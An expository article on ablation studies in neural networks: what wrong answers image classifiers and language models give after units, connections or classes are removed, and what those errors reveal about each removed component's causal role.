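# What a Model Predicts Instead After Part of It Is Removed, and What That Shows About Cause

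## What does it mean to ask where a model's errors go?

Ablation is a method for finding out what the parts of a trained neural network do. A researcher disables one part, runs the rest of the network as before, and compares the answers with those of the intact network. The idea comes from neuroscience. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) modeled their work on experiments in which neuroscientists damage a region of an animal's brain in a controlled way and observe which abilities suffer. The method is now routine in neural network research. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes the usual practice as setting one part's contribution to zero, measuring performance again, and reading any drop as evidence that the part was causally responsible for some computation.

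Researchers usually measure performance by accuracy, the share of inputs that the network gets right. Accuracy counts all wrong answers the same. A damaged network that mistakes a leopard for a jaguar loses as much accuracy as one that mistakes it for a truck, although the two mistakes suggest different kinds of damage. We need to explain how a network arrives at an answer before we can ask which wrong answers appear after an ablation and whether they carry information about the missing part.

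### From an input to an answer

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes. It passes a picture through a series of layers to compute one score, called a logit, for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) studies a typical case, a network that sorts photographs of aircraft into 70 families. The network's last feature stage divides a picture into a seven-by-seven grid and describes each cell with 768 numbers. The network then averages these descriptions over the grid and computes the 70 logits from the average. It classifies 92.2% of test photographs correctly.

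A language model does much the same with a far longer list. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it would continue the text. After "The Colosseum is in", a model that has learned the fact gives "Rome" the highest score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. This keeps the tokens in the same order, so "Rome" also has the highest probability.

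Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes their computation step by step. Each token starts as a list of numbers, its embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from the current and earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which processes each position separately using many small units called neurons. The heads and feed-forward blocks add their outputs to the list of numbers instead of overwriting it. The running sum is called the residual stream, a view of the transformer that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Later layers take this sum as input, and it is the only channel between one layer and the next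 (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). At the end, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding up afterwards. The score of any answer therefore splits into separate contributions:

*score of an answer = contribution of the embedding + contributions of all attention heads + contributions of all feed-forward blocks*

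*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) takes the split down to single units. A unit's contribution is its activation (the number it outputs for this input) multiplied by how far its fixed output direction points towards the answer. Just before the unembedding, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor that depends on the stream's overall size, so the contributions add up exactly only if that factor is held fixed. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number changes the model's confidence but not the order of the scores.

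A component is any part that a researcher can remove on its own. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) define a component as anything that adds its output to the residual stream, from a whole attention layer down to one neuron. A component can also be a direction in the activations, called a feature, that a second, smaller network has learned to identify. Sharma removed eight features from the aircraft classifier, including one that responds mainly to the rear landing gear of the Boeing 737. Many image classifiers also have a residual stream. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) ablated blocks that write to the residual stream in five of these classifiers.

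### Removing a component

A component outputs a list of numbers that later components need as input, so ablating it means replacing those numbers with others. Li and Janson (2024) state in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that the removal is total only if the replacement is statistically independent of the model's current input, so that it carries no information about that input.

- Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros.
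- Mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the output that the same component gave on another input, drawn at random.

They can give different results, since a replacement may mislead later components as well as withhold information from them.

Removing a component changes an answer's score in two ways. The component's own contribution disappears, and later components receive a different input, which may change what they contribute. The component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score, not counting any change in later components. Its total effect is the whole change in the score when it is removed, including any change in what later components contribute.

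McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a language model with seven billion parameters. To find a layer's total effect, they overwrote its output, let the rest of the computation run, and compared the score with that of a normal run. To find its direct effect, they did the same but held every other component at its value from the normal run. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, because their outputs affected the score through later layers. The direct effect can also be larger than the total effect. Rushing and Nanda describe an attention head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, though removing it lowers that score by only 0.2. Later components make up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair.

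A component has a direct effect and a total effect on every possible answer, including the wrong ones. McGrath and colleagues measured effects on the token that the intact model scored highest, and Rushing and Nanda measured them on the correct next token. These measurements show how much support an answer lost, but identifying the answer that replaces it also requires measuring the effects on its rivals.

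### An invented example: the leopard

Suppose that a classifier with four classes receives a photograph of a leopard. All the numbers here are invented. The intact network scores leopard at 6.0, jaguar at 5.2, house cat at 3.1 and truck at −1. Part A contributes 1.5 to leopard and 0.2 to jaguar; it might respond to a pattern of spots that is more typical of leopards. Part B contributes 3.0 to both leopard and jaguar; it might respond to the build of a big cat. The table shows what happens when each part is removed. The last row shows what happens if a later part reacts to the removal of A by adding 1.2 to leopard.

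| Network | Leopard | Jaguar | House cat | Truck | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6.0 | 5.2 | 3.1 | −1.0 | leopard |
| Without A | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.1 | −1.0 | jaguar |
| Without B | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 | −1.0 | house cat |
| Without A, later part reacts | 5.7 | 5.0 | 3.1 | −1.0 | leopard |

Without A, the network still has plenty of evidence for a big cat but too little to pick the right one, so it predicts the wrong big cat. Without B, most of the evidence for big cats is gone. The remaining evidence favours a cat of some kind, and house cat scores highest by a tenth of a point, which is a more distant error. In the last row, the network makes no error. Part A's direct effect on leopard is still 1.5, but removing A lowers the leopard score by only 0.3, so someone looking only at the answer might conclude that A does nothing.

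In general, a rival overtakes the right answer when the ablation lowers the right answer's score more than the rival's, by an amount greater than the original gap between them. If several rivals overtake it, the one with the highest score becomes the answer. In the table, jaguar starts 0.8 behind leopard and overtakes it when A is removed, because the removal lowers leopard's score by 1.3 more than jaguar's. House cat starts 2.9 behind and overtakes leopard when B is removed, because the removal lowers leopard's score by 3.0 and leaves house cat's unchanged. Removing B doesn't change the gap between leopard and jaguar, so jaguar cannot become the answer, however much evidence B supplied.

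Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, observed the same competition between scores in 802 altered copies of 19 open language models. Most of the methods made a model smaller or more efficient, including by deleting weights or whole layers, so the damage was generally more diffuse than the loss of one component. Where the top two tokens were close, the alterations widened the gap between them about as often as they narrowed it, and only a narrowing larger than the gap could swap the two. In other cases a token ranked below the top two overtook the leader, and these cases grew faster with the size of the disturbance than swaps between the top two.

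The model's answer after a removal depends as much on the evidence that remains as on the evidence that was lost. Suppose a second photograph shows a leopard lying on the bonnet of a truck, with the same scores for the three cats but 3.5 for truck. Removing B now changes the answer to truck instead of house cat. B contributed nothing to the truck score in either photograph, so the new answer doesn't show that B had anything to do with vehicles. In a third photograph, the house cat score is only 2.0, so leopard, at 3.0, is still the answer after B is removed, without any later part reacting.

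We should be similarly cautious about near misses. Jaguar was already the runner-up in the intact network, so any disturbance that lowered leopard's score by 0.8 more than jaguar's would have closed the gap. *Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) shows that the mistakes of undamaged image classifiers tend to follow the similarities between classes that the networks have learned, and follow them more closely in networks that encode a deeper hierarchy of classes. We would expect a network to mistake a leopard for a jaguar after losing a part that distinguishes the two, but we would often expect the same mistake from a slightly noisier network.

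### Counting the destinations

The standard summary of a model's predictions on a whole test set is the confusion matrix, a table with one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. Each cell gives the share of images in the row's class that the model assigned to the column's class. The cells on the diagonal show correct predictions, and each of the others shows how often the model mistook one particular class for another.

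*Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) shows how much such a table can reveal. Its experiments altered the pictures rather than the network, but the same patterns are worth looking for after an ablation. Some confusions between similar classes, such as dog and bear, were already present on clean pictures and became more frequent. One perspective distortion instead made the network label pictures of many classes "clock", perhaps because the distorted picture on its black background looked like a wall clock.

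The confusion matrix of an ablated network mixes the errors that the ablation caused with those that the network made anyway. To isolate the new ones, one keeps only the inputs that the intact network got right and the ablated network gets wrong. The destination of errors is the distribution of answers on these inputs:

*D(j) = P(new answer = j, given that the intact model was right and the ablated model is wrong)*

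Suppose the intact network recognises 900 of 1,000 leopard photographs. Without A, it fails on 90 of those 900 and labels 81 as jaguar, 6 as house cat and 3 as truck. The destination of errors is then 90% jaguar, 7% house cat and 3% truck. Without B, it also fails on 90 of the 900, but labels 9 as jaguar, 72 as house cat and 9 as truck, so the destination is 10% jaguar, 80% house cat and 10% truck. If neither removal corrects any of the 100 photographs that the intact network got wrong, accuracy on leopards falls from 90% to 81% in both cases.

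The distribution adds up to one however few errors there are, so it means little without the count. Three new errors are weak evidence even if they all go to jaguar. It also helps to compute the distribution separately for each true class, since mistaking a leopard for a jaguar is a much smaller error than mistaking a lorry for one.

Judging how close a wrong answer is to the right one requires a measure of distance between answers. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) pointed out that the usual error measures count all mistakes equally, and instead used a measure based on a tree of categories. This idea dates from the creation of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The severity of a mistake is the height of the smallest category that contains both the true class and the predicted one. In a small tree where big cats belong to cats, cats to animals and animals to objects, mistaking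 a leopard for a jaguar has severity 1, for a house cat 2 and for a truck 4. Language models have no standard tree of answers, and which answers count as related depends on the task. If the question is where the Colosseum is, "Paris" is a plausible near miss because it is at least a city, while "Thursday" is not a place.

### What the fall in accuracy leaves out

Accuracy loss does not distinguish these cases. On the first leopard photograph, it is the same whether the model predicts jaguar or house cat instead. It is zero if a later part makes up for the loss of A, if the removed part contributed nothing, or if the removed part contributed 0.5 to leopard but leopard still leads by 0.3 without it.

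The change in accuracy over a test set also leaves out detail, because it reflects only the difference between new errors and new corrections. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compiled 1,707 comparisons between a compressed language model and its original on a given task. In 145 of them the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. That proportion may not carry over to ablation, which removes one component, whereas compression alters the whole model, but new errors and corrections cancel out in the same way. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) had already proposed counting these changed answers, called flips. A count of flips includes the changes that cancel out in accuracy, but it doesn't record which answers the model gave instead.

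Accuracy for each class is more informative, and some early ablation studies reported it. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing one unit from an image classifier barely changed overall accuracy but sharply reduced accuracy on a few classes. Meyes and colleagues removed one unit from a small network that classified handwritten digits, and overall accuracy fell by 44.5 percentage points. Accuracy on ones, fours, sevens and nines fell by more than 80 points each, while several other digits lost fewer than 10. These figures come from the diagonal of the confusion matrix. The other entries in each row would show whether, for example, fours were misclassified as nines or as sixes. Removing a different unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7. The damaged network may have become more likely to predict "five"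 for any digit, which would raise accuracy on fives and lower it on other digits, but accuracy by class is not enough to confirm this.

Finer measures use the scores themselves. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that accuracy can make a substantial contributor look unimportant because removing it doesn't change the answer, and can give all the credit to whichever contributor's removal does. They trust the logit difference most, which is the score of the right answer minus that of a named competitor. It would register the partial damage in the last row of the leopard table, where leopard's lead over jaguar shrinks from 0.8 to 0.7. But the result depends on which competitor is chosen. Removing B leaves the difference between leopard and jaguar at 0.8, even though the network now answers house cat. The difference between leopard and house cat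 falls from 2.9 to −0.1.

Sharma's margin always uses the strongest competitor, so there is no need to choose one. In the leopard example, the margin falls from 0.8 to −0.5 without A and to −0.1 without B, so removing B looks less damaging even though it produces the more distant error. The probability of leopard gives the same ranking, dropping from 66% to 34% without A and to 39% without B.

Probability and accuracy can even move in opposite directions. Kousar and Zia found that removing one block from an image classifier raised the average probability of the true class but lowered accuracy. They therefore also recorded the true class's rank among all the scores, which does not change when a network merely becomes more or less confident. Rank shows how many classes score higher than the right one, but not which. Removing A and removing B each lower leopard by one place, but jaguar moves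 above it in one case and house cat in the other.

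## What do classifiers predict instead when units or connections are removed?

Wrong answers are easier to analyse in a classifier than in a language model, because every answer comes from a fixed list that someone has often already sorted into categories. Few ablation studies have examined which wrong answers a damaged classifier gives. One that did is *Modeling Neurodegeneration in silico With Deep Learning* (Tuladhar, Moore and colleagues, 2021), which damaged image classifiers to imitate posterior cortical atrophy, a form of Alzheimer's disease that affects the visual part of the brain and leaves patients unable to recognise objects.

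### Cutting connections at random

They trained 25 copies of VGG-19, a classifier with 16 convolutional layers followed by two layers of 1,000 units each. The training set was CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The classes form 20 superclasses of five, such as flowers, insects and vehicles, but the networks learned only from the class labels, not the superclasses. On average, the intact networks classified 76.48% of 10,000 test photographs correctly.

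Tuladhar and colleagues then set a random 0.1% of each network's connection weights to zero, tested the network, cut another 0.1%, and so on, without restoring any weights. They made cuts across all layers, in a different random sequence for each copy. After each round, they looked up the superclass of every wrong answer. If a network labeled a rose as a tulip, for example, the answer was wrong but its superclass was right.

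In the intact networks, 39.37% of errors fell within the right superclass. The paper puts chance at 5%, or one superclass in 20. A guess spread evenly over the 99 wrong classes would land in the right superclass about 4% of the time, because only four of those classes belong to it. Accuracy dropped measurably once 0.2% of the connections were removed, but the share of errors within the right superclass stayed at its intact level until 1.3% were removed. After that, the errors became more random. With 30% of the connections removed, accuracy was down to 1%, the level of guessing.

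These figures include errors that the intact networks also made, so they don't exactly measure the destination of errors as defined above. An intact network makes about 2,350 errors on the test set, of which about 925 are near misses. Suppose that damage adds 650 errors without changing the old ones. If the new errors were scattered at random, the share of near misses would fall from 39% to about 32%. If the share stays the same, about 39% of the new errors must be near misses too. A lightly damaged network therefore seems to make more of the mistakes it was already prone to. The damage did not produce a special tendency towards near misses, although the paper compares the pattern to that of patients with visual agnosia, who may misidentify a fork as a knife.

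### Why broad categories outlast fine ones

Tuladhar and colleagues also measured how differently the network represented each pair of test photographs, using one minus the correlation between their activations in the last hidden layer. They then compared the table of these differences in a damaged network with the table from the same network when intact. The differences between superclasses, and between broader groups such as animate and inanimate things, survived damage better than those between individual objects. Even after accuracy had fallen to chance, the damaged network's table still resembled the intact one more than a scrambled table did.

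This shows the order in which distinctions disappear, but not why. A plausible explanation is that similar classes have scores that are easier to confuse. Each score is a weighted sum of the activations in the last hidden layer. Roses and tulips produce similar activations, so the gap between their scores depends on a small part of the pattern, whereas a rose and a bus differ in many activations. Random cuts disturb all the scores, and a disturbance large enough to close the gap between rose and tulip may be far too small to close the gap between rose and bus.

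Suppose that on a photograph of a rose, the other four flowers score 2 points below rose and the 95 remaining classes score 8 points below. The damage shifts each gap by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve around zero. If the typical shift (the standard deviation) is 1 point, each of the other flowers has a 2.3% chance of overtaking rose and the remaining classes have practically none, so nearly every error is another flower. If the typical shift is 8 points, each of the other flowers has a 40% chance and each remaining class has a 16% chance. On average, between one and two flowers and about 15 classes from outside the flower superclass score above rose, so most errors are classes that aren't flowers.

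The numbers are invented, but they reproduce both phases of the experiment. Errors stay within the correct broad category while the damage is small and become scattered once it is large. The numbers also show why this change doesn't require a special part of the network that stores "flower": more evidence separates broad categories, so the network can still tell them apart after more damage.

### Removing chosen units

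Random cuts across a whole network can't show what any one component does, so researchers have also removed units that respond to something recognisable. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. These losses barely affect overall accuracy because each class makes up only 1/365 of the test set, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers the overall figure by 0.06 points.

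Removing another unit, which responds to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it on fountains and hot springs. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed individually. Zhou and colleagues also removed units one after another, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units this way lowered accuracy on the class by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference.

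The classes that lost accuracy clearly depended on what the removed units detected. The paper reports only the accuracy for each class, so it doesn't show whether the model classified youth hostels as some other kind of room once the evidence for beds was gone.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, removed whole groups of units from a version of AlexNet that had learned to tell individual images apart without labels. They showed the network the kind of pictures that neuroscientists use to locate specialised brain regions, and found separate groups of units that respond most to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. They then trained a final layer to sort the network's output into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and silenced one group at a time.

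Each removal hurt performance on different classes. Without the face units, the network did worst on several dog breeds and on objects that people often appear with, such as seat belts and cradles. Without the body units, it did poorly on animals and clothing. Removing the scene units affected places and large objects, and removing the word units affected insects, padlocks, wallets and dust jackets. The ten classes hurt most by removing the face units dropped by 53.2 points on average, but they gained 2.4 points when Prince and colleagues removed the scene units instead.

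Prince and colleagues used one set of pictures to pick the ten classes out of 1,000 that lost the most accuracy, and a separate set to measure their losses. Using the same pictures for both would have exaggerated the damage, since some classes look bad by chance. They also removed random groups of the same number of units, and the losses did not vary meaningfully from class to class. The more strongly a class activated a group of units in the intact network, the more accuracy it tended to lose when that group was removed, with an average correlation of −0.57 between activation and the change in accuracy. With random groups, the correlation was close to zero.

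In their accuracy figures, a picture counted as correct if the right class was among the five with the highest scores. A photograph of a beagle that now scored highest as another hound would still count as correct if beagle came second. A loss of 53 points therefore means that on many pictures at least five classes came to score higher than the right one, which is a much larger change than a swap with the most similar class. They do not report which classes these were.

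Meyes and colleagues worked on a much smaller scale. Their digit classifier, described earlier, has only 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, and recognises 94.6% of test digits. They also found a unit whose removal lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points and affected the digit 1 far more than any other. Four of the 20 units in the first layer hardly mattered. The paper also plots the test digits on a map that places similar images close together. After several of the removals, the newly misclassified digits lay mostly in the same parts of the map. Removing a unit that recognises some feature of handwriting should have this effect, because all the digits with that feature would fail together. The map does not show what the network predicted for these digits instead.

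### How a class can gain

In all of these experiments, accuracy on some classes rose after a removal. Zhou and colleagues saw slight gains in classes that had no evident connection with the removed unit. Meyes and colleagues found gains with nearly every unit they removed, and again in a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet.

Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, took a transformer that had learned general features of sound without labels and used it to sort music clips into ten genres. They found 26 neurons, out of nearly 37,000, that respond selectively to both classical music and jazz. Setting the outputs of these neurons to zero improved accuracy on country and pop, while silencing 26 random neurons changed nothing. In a second test, on recordings of emotional speech, they silenced 22 neurons that respond selectively to both angry and happy voices. Accuracy fell on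 those two emotions and changed little on the rest.

Removing a part can correct an error as well as cause one, because it can change the classes' scores by different amounts. Suppose the digit classifier scores a badly written five as 4.4 for three and 4.0 for five. One unit contributes 1.0 to the score for three and 0.3 to the score for five. Without that unit, three drops to 3.4 and five to 3.7, so the network gives the right answer.

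The same unit will usually be useful on other images. On a picture of a three, the intact network might score three at 4.6 and five at 4.3. If removing the unit lowers these scores to 3.6 and 4.0, the network mistakes the three for a five. Losing the unit's evidence for "three" therefore helps the network recognise some fives but makes it misread some threes. Meyes and colleagues suspect that a trade-off of this kind occurred in training, and that the network may have given up a few digits to recognise many more of the others.

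Kawamura and colleagues explain their result in a similar way. They suggest that the network relied too heavily on the neurons for classical music and jazz, and that silencing them removed earlier misclassifications. If so, the network must have labelled some country and pop clips as classical or jazz before the removal and labelled them correctly afterwards. A confusion matrix would make this easy to check. It would also show whether the network had simply begun to choose country and pop more often, as may have happened with the fives in the digit classifier.

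Small gains in accuracy may be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test pictures for each kind of place, so correctly classifying two more borderline pictures raises a class's accuracy by a full percentage point. With 365 classes, almost any disturbance would raise a few by that much. This fits their observation that the classes that gained had nothing in common with the removed unit. The 2.4-point gain that Prince and colleagues found could also be due to chance, or to weaker competition from scene classes for a place in the top five.

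The table lists what each of these studies recorded about the answers of the damaged networks.

| Study | What it removed | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Tuladhar and colleagues | Random connections, in growing numbers | Share of all errors within the right superclass |
| Zhou and colleagues | Single units, and series of units | Accuracy for each class |
| Meyes and colleagues | Single units, pairs of units, groups of filters | Accuracy for each class, and a map of the misclassified digits |
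| Prince and colleagues | Units that respond to faces, bodies, scenes or words | Top-five accuracy for each class |
| Kawamura and colleagues | Neurons shared by two classes | Changes in performance for each class |

Only Tuladhar and colleagues recorded what the network predicted instead, and they recorded only whether the new prediction fell within the correct superclass. The studies that removed targeted components, which could show the most about a component's role, did not report the new predictions. We know that recognizing youth hostels depends on a unit that detects beds and that recognizing dog breeds depends on units that detect faces, but not which labels the networks gave those images after the units were removed.

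### A network that never learned the class

Research on class unlearning has paid more attention to wrong answers. It aims to make a trained classifier behave as if it had never been trained on one of its classes, for instance because privacy law lets people demand that their data be deleted. The standard comparison is with a network trained from scratch on all the other classes. That network gets every picture of the missing class wrong, and its answers show which labels a model gives pictures when it has learned nothing about their class.

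In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) trained a classifier on all the photographs in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, except those of automobiles. The classifier labelled most automobiles as trucks, and its representations of automobiles no longer formed their own cluster but mixed with those of trucks. In *Label-Agnostic Forgetting*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a similar change in a network trained on pictures of clothes without T-shirts. Its representations of T-shirts moved towards those of shirts and overlapped more with them.

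To measure this attraction, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained a simple test to separate pictures of trucks from pictures of the other remaining classes, using only the truck score. When they applied it to automobiles, it classified 90.1% of them as trucks. The same procedure classified 74.9% of beavers as shrews in a network trained without beavers, and 74.6% of eights as threes in a digit classifier trained without eights. These percentages measure how similar the scores are, not how often the networks themselves labelled the pictures as trucks, shrews or threes.

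The wrong answers of a retrained network differ from those that we would get by deleting the class from the intact network's list of answers. Take the leopard from the previous section. The intact network gave leopard a probability of 66%, jaguar 30%, house cat 4% and truck almost nothing. If we delete leopard and scale up the rest to add up to one, jaguar gets 89% and house cat 11%. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that retrained networks favour the closest neighbours even more strongly than this. They approximate the effect by multiplying each probability by a factor that grows with the similarity between that class and the missing one:

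*new probability of class j = p(j) × e^(β × s(j)), divided by the sum of the same expression over all remaining classes*

Here *p(j)* is the intact network's probability for class *j*, *s(j)* is the similarity between *j* and the missing class, and *β* sets the strength of the effect. If jaguar has a similarity of 1, house cat 0.5 and truck 0, and *β* is 2, then jaguar rises to 96% and house cat falls to 4%. For a network trained to match the scaled-up probabilities without this similarity correction, only 47.2% of the pictures of the missing class passed the test for the neighbouring class, compared with 90.1% for a retrained network.

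Training probably explains the difference. When an ordinary network trains on a picture of an automobile, its truck score for similar pictures goes down. A network trained without automobiles never receives this correction, so its training does not prevent it from labeling automobiles as trucks. Ablation after training leaves these corrections in place wherever the surviving parts encode them. The answers of an ablated network and a retrained one may therefore differ in detail even if neither can identify automobiles.

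### Where the forgotten pictures go

Retraining from scratch takes a lot of computation, so most unlearning methods alter the existing network instead. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* compares several of them across all ten classes of CIFAR-10. Brief further training on the remaining classes and a method called SalUn both reduced accuracy on the missing class to zero, as retraining does. Yet the test for the neighbouring class accepted 84.8% of the missing class's pictures after further training and 9.6% after SalUn, compared with 95.3% in retrained networks. SalUn gives the unwanted pictures random labels and retrains the weights that matter most for them, so it is unsurprising that they stop resembling the neighbouring class.

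*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) applied an unlearning method to the willow class of CIFAR-100 and found that 25% of willow images were then classified as palm trees, 17% as forests and 14% as oaks. Forest is a sensible mistake for a willow, but the measure that Tuladhar and colleagues used would count it as a distant error, because CIFAR-100 puts forests in the superclass of outdoor scenes and willows in the superclass of trees. Mistaking a beaver for a shrew would also count as distant, because beavers are classed as aquatic mammals and shrews as small mammals. Some of the 61% of errors that fell outside the right superclass in the intact networks may have been near misses of this kind.

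In *NOVO*, Roy, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) built a vision transformer that learns a separate key for each class and can recognise the class only while its key is present. Withdrawing a key needs no further training, which makes it somewhat like an ablation, although the network has been trained for it. They trained the model on the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 and withdrew one key at a time. The model then classified aquatic mammals mostly as fish, and large carnivores as large omnivores and herbivores. Two of the superclasses are vehicles, and when the key for the first was withdrawn, the model classified its images as the second about 82% of the time.

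The classifier labelled people as non-insect invertebrates, a group that includes crabs and snails. Roy and colleagues explain that no remaining class resembled people. A classifier has to choose the highest-scoring class, even when none is a close match and the result looks absurd. If an ablation had caused the same error, we might have taken it as a sign of severe or widespread damage, but here it followed from the loss of a single class.

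### How confident the wrong answers are

Confidence might separate a near miss from a missing class, since a network with no training on a class should have low confidence about it. *PeriUn* (2026) provides some evidence for this by comparing a network with another trained without some of the same pictures. The second network was less confident and less accurate on the pictures left out of its training. It was most often wrong on those that the first network had classified with low confidence, which lie far from the centre of their class.

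*Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) reports a much larger difference for whole classes. In CIFAR-10 networks that had unlearned one class, the wrong answers on that class had an average confidence of 0.261, compared with 0.963 for correct answers on the other classes. But these figures are for a method called Bad Teacher, which trains the network to copy an incompetent model on pictures of the unwanted class, so low confidence is roughly what the training is meant to produce. Retrained networks, as described above, concentrate their probability on the most similar classes, so a network that has never been trained on automobiles may classify one as a truck with high confidence.

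### What a near miss can show

When an ablated classifier calls a rose a tulip, this does not necessarily mean that it still recognises a flower and has lost only the finer distinction. The retrained networks can give the same answer without any training on roses, because roses look like tulips and no other class fits better.

A result in *NOVO* suggests how well a classifier can use resemblance alone to categorize kinds of object left out of its training. Roy and colleagues retrained networks to name only the superclass of each CIFAR picture, without showing them one kind of object from a superclass, such as babies, lamps or mushrooms. Across five such kinds, the networks put 54.3% of the missing objects in the right superclass, compared with 95.4% for networks trained on everything and 5% for guessing. Some of this success may come from earlier training on a larger collection of photographs,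 which Roy and colleagues used for other networks of this design and which may have contained similar objects.

A near miss can thus occur when a network has lost a distinguishing detail, when it has lost the whole class and, as the intact networks of Tuladhar and colleagues show, when it has no damage at all. The class predicted instead is more informative when it is not the one expected in any of these cases. If removing a unit made a network mistake automobiles for ships, while both intact and retrained networks mistook them for trucks, the unit would probably have some specific connection with the difference between automobiles and ships. Establishing that would also require comparing the removal with unrelated disturbances of the same size, such as those that Kousar and Zia used for blocks in MambaVision.

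Two networks can differ in their internal activations even when their answers do not. Dehghani and colleagues tested how easily a classifier could regain a missing class without any real pictures of it. They generated random activations for the last layer, selected those that the classifier was least sure about, labelled them as the missing class and retrained only that layer. This restored accuracy on real horses to 98.7% in a network that had unlearned horses with Bad Teacher. The same procedure reached 37.7% in a network trained without horses. The first network had stopped answering "horse" but still represented horses separately from other animals. The second could also partly tell them apart, using features it had learned from the other nine classes.

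## What wrong answers do language models give when one step is removed?

When a language model needs more than one step to answer a question, a wrong answer can be partly right. For example, 15 plus 93 is 108. An answer of 118 has the correct last digit but is ten too high, while 109 is nearly the right size but has the wrong last digit. If removing a component leads to one of these errors and not the other, the error is a clue to what the component did.

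### Adding 15 and 93

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found both kinds of error in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. (This is a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who removed units from AlexNet.) They trained the model further on sums of two numbers up to 260, worded in ways such as "Put together 15 and 93". Every number up to 520 is a single token for this model, so it picks the whole answer at once, as a classifier picks a class. It got 99.74% of 3,420 test sums right, missing only about nine, so almost every error that appears after a removal is new.

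The model's scores for the numbers from 0 to 520 form a curve, which Fourier analysis splits into waves of different lengths. A wave with a period of 520 rises and falls once over the whole range, so it raises the scores of a broad stretch of numbers. A wave with a period of 2 raises the scores of either all the even numbers or all the odd ones, and a wave with a period of 10 does so most for numbers with the same last digit. Shorter waves have higher frequencies. In GPT-2-XL, the strongest short waves have periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. For 15 + 93, the sum of the five largest waves is enough to give 108 the highest score.

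An invented example shows why the model needs both kinds. Suppose the correct answer is 108, but the long waves peak at 110, where they contribute 5 points, and contribute 0.1 less for each step away. Three short waves, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, each contribute their maximum of 1 point at 108.

| Candidate | Long waves | Short waves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 6.8 |
| 107 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
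| 108 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 7.8 |
| 109 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.0 |
| 110 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 118 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 7.2 |

Without the short waves the answer is 110, which is close but has the wrong last digit. Without the long waves, 98, 108, 118 and every other number ending in 8 are tied, so the answer ends in the right digit but can be wrong by any multiple of ten.

To test this in the real model, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long or the short waves from the outputs of the attention layers, the feed-forward blocks (MLPs), or both. The cutoff between long and short was a period of about 10. They removed only the part of each output that would add the chosen waves to the scores. The table shows the model's accuracy after each removal.

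| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| Short | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

Removing the long waves from the MLPs made the model's answers wrong by multiples of ten, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. When the short waves were removed from attention instead, every error was smaller than 6. The MLPs therefore supply most of the information about the answer's size, and attention supplies much of the information about its last digit, though the MLPs supply some of that too. Removing the short waves from the MLPs alone lowers accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, and removing them from attention alone lowers it by 21.4, but removing them from both lowers it by 72.7, far more than the two losses added together.

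Part of this result follows from the method. Removing short waves from the scores leaves a broad peak, which produces small errors. Zhou and colleagues showed this by keeping a single wave. With only the wave with period 520, the model's answers formed a bell curve around the correct one and missed it 96.5% of the time. With only the wave with period 2, its answers were correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time. But the method did not determine in advance where the waves came from. If the long waves had come from attention, removing them from the MLPs would have done little.

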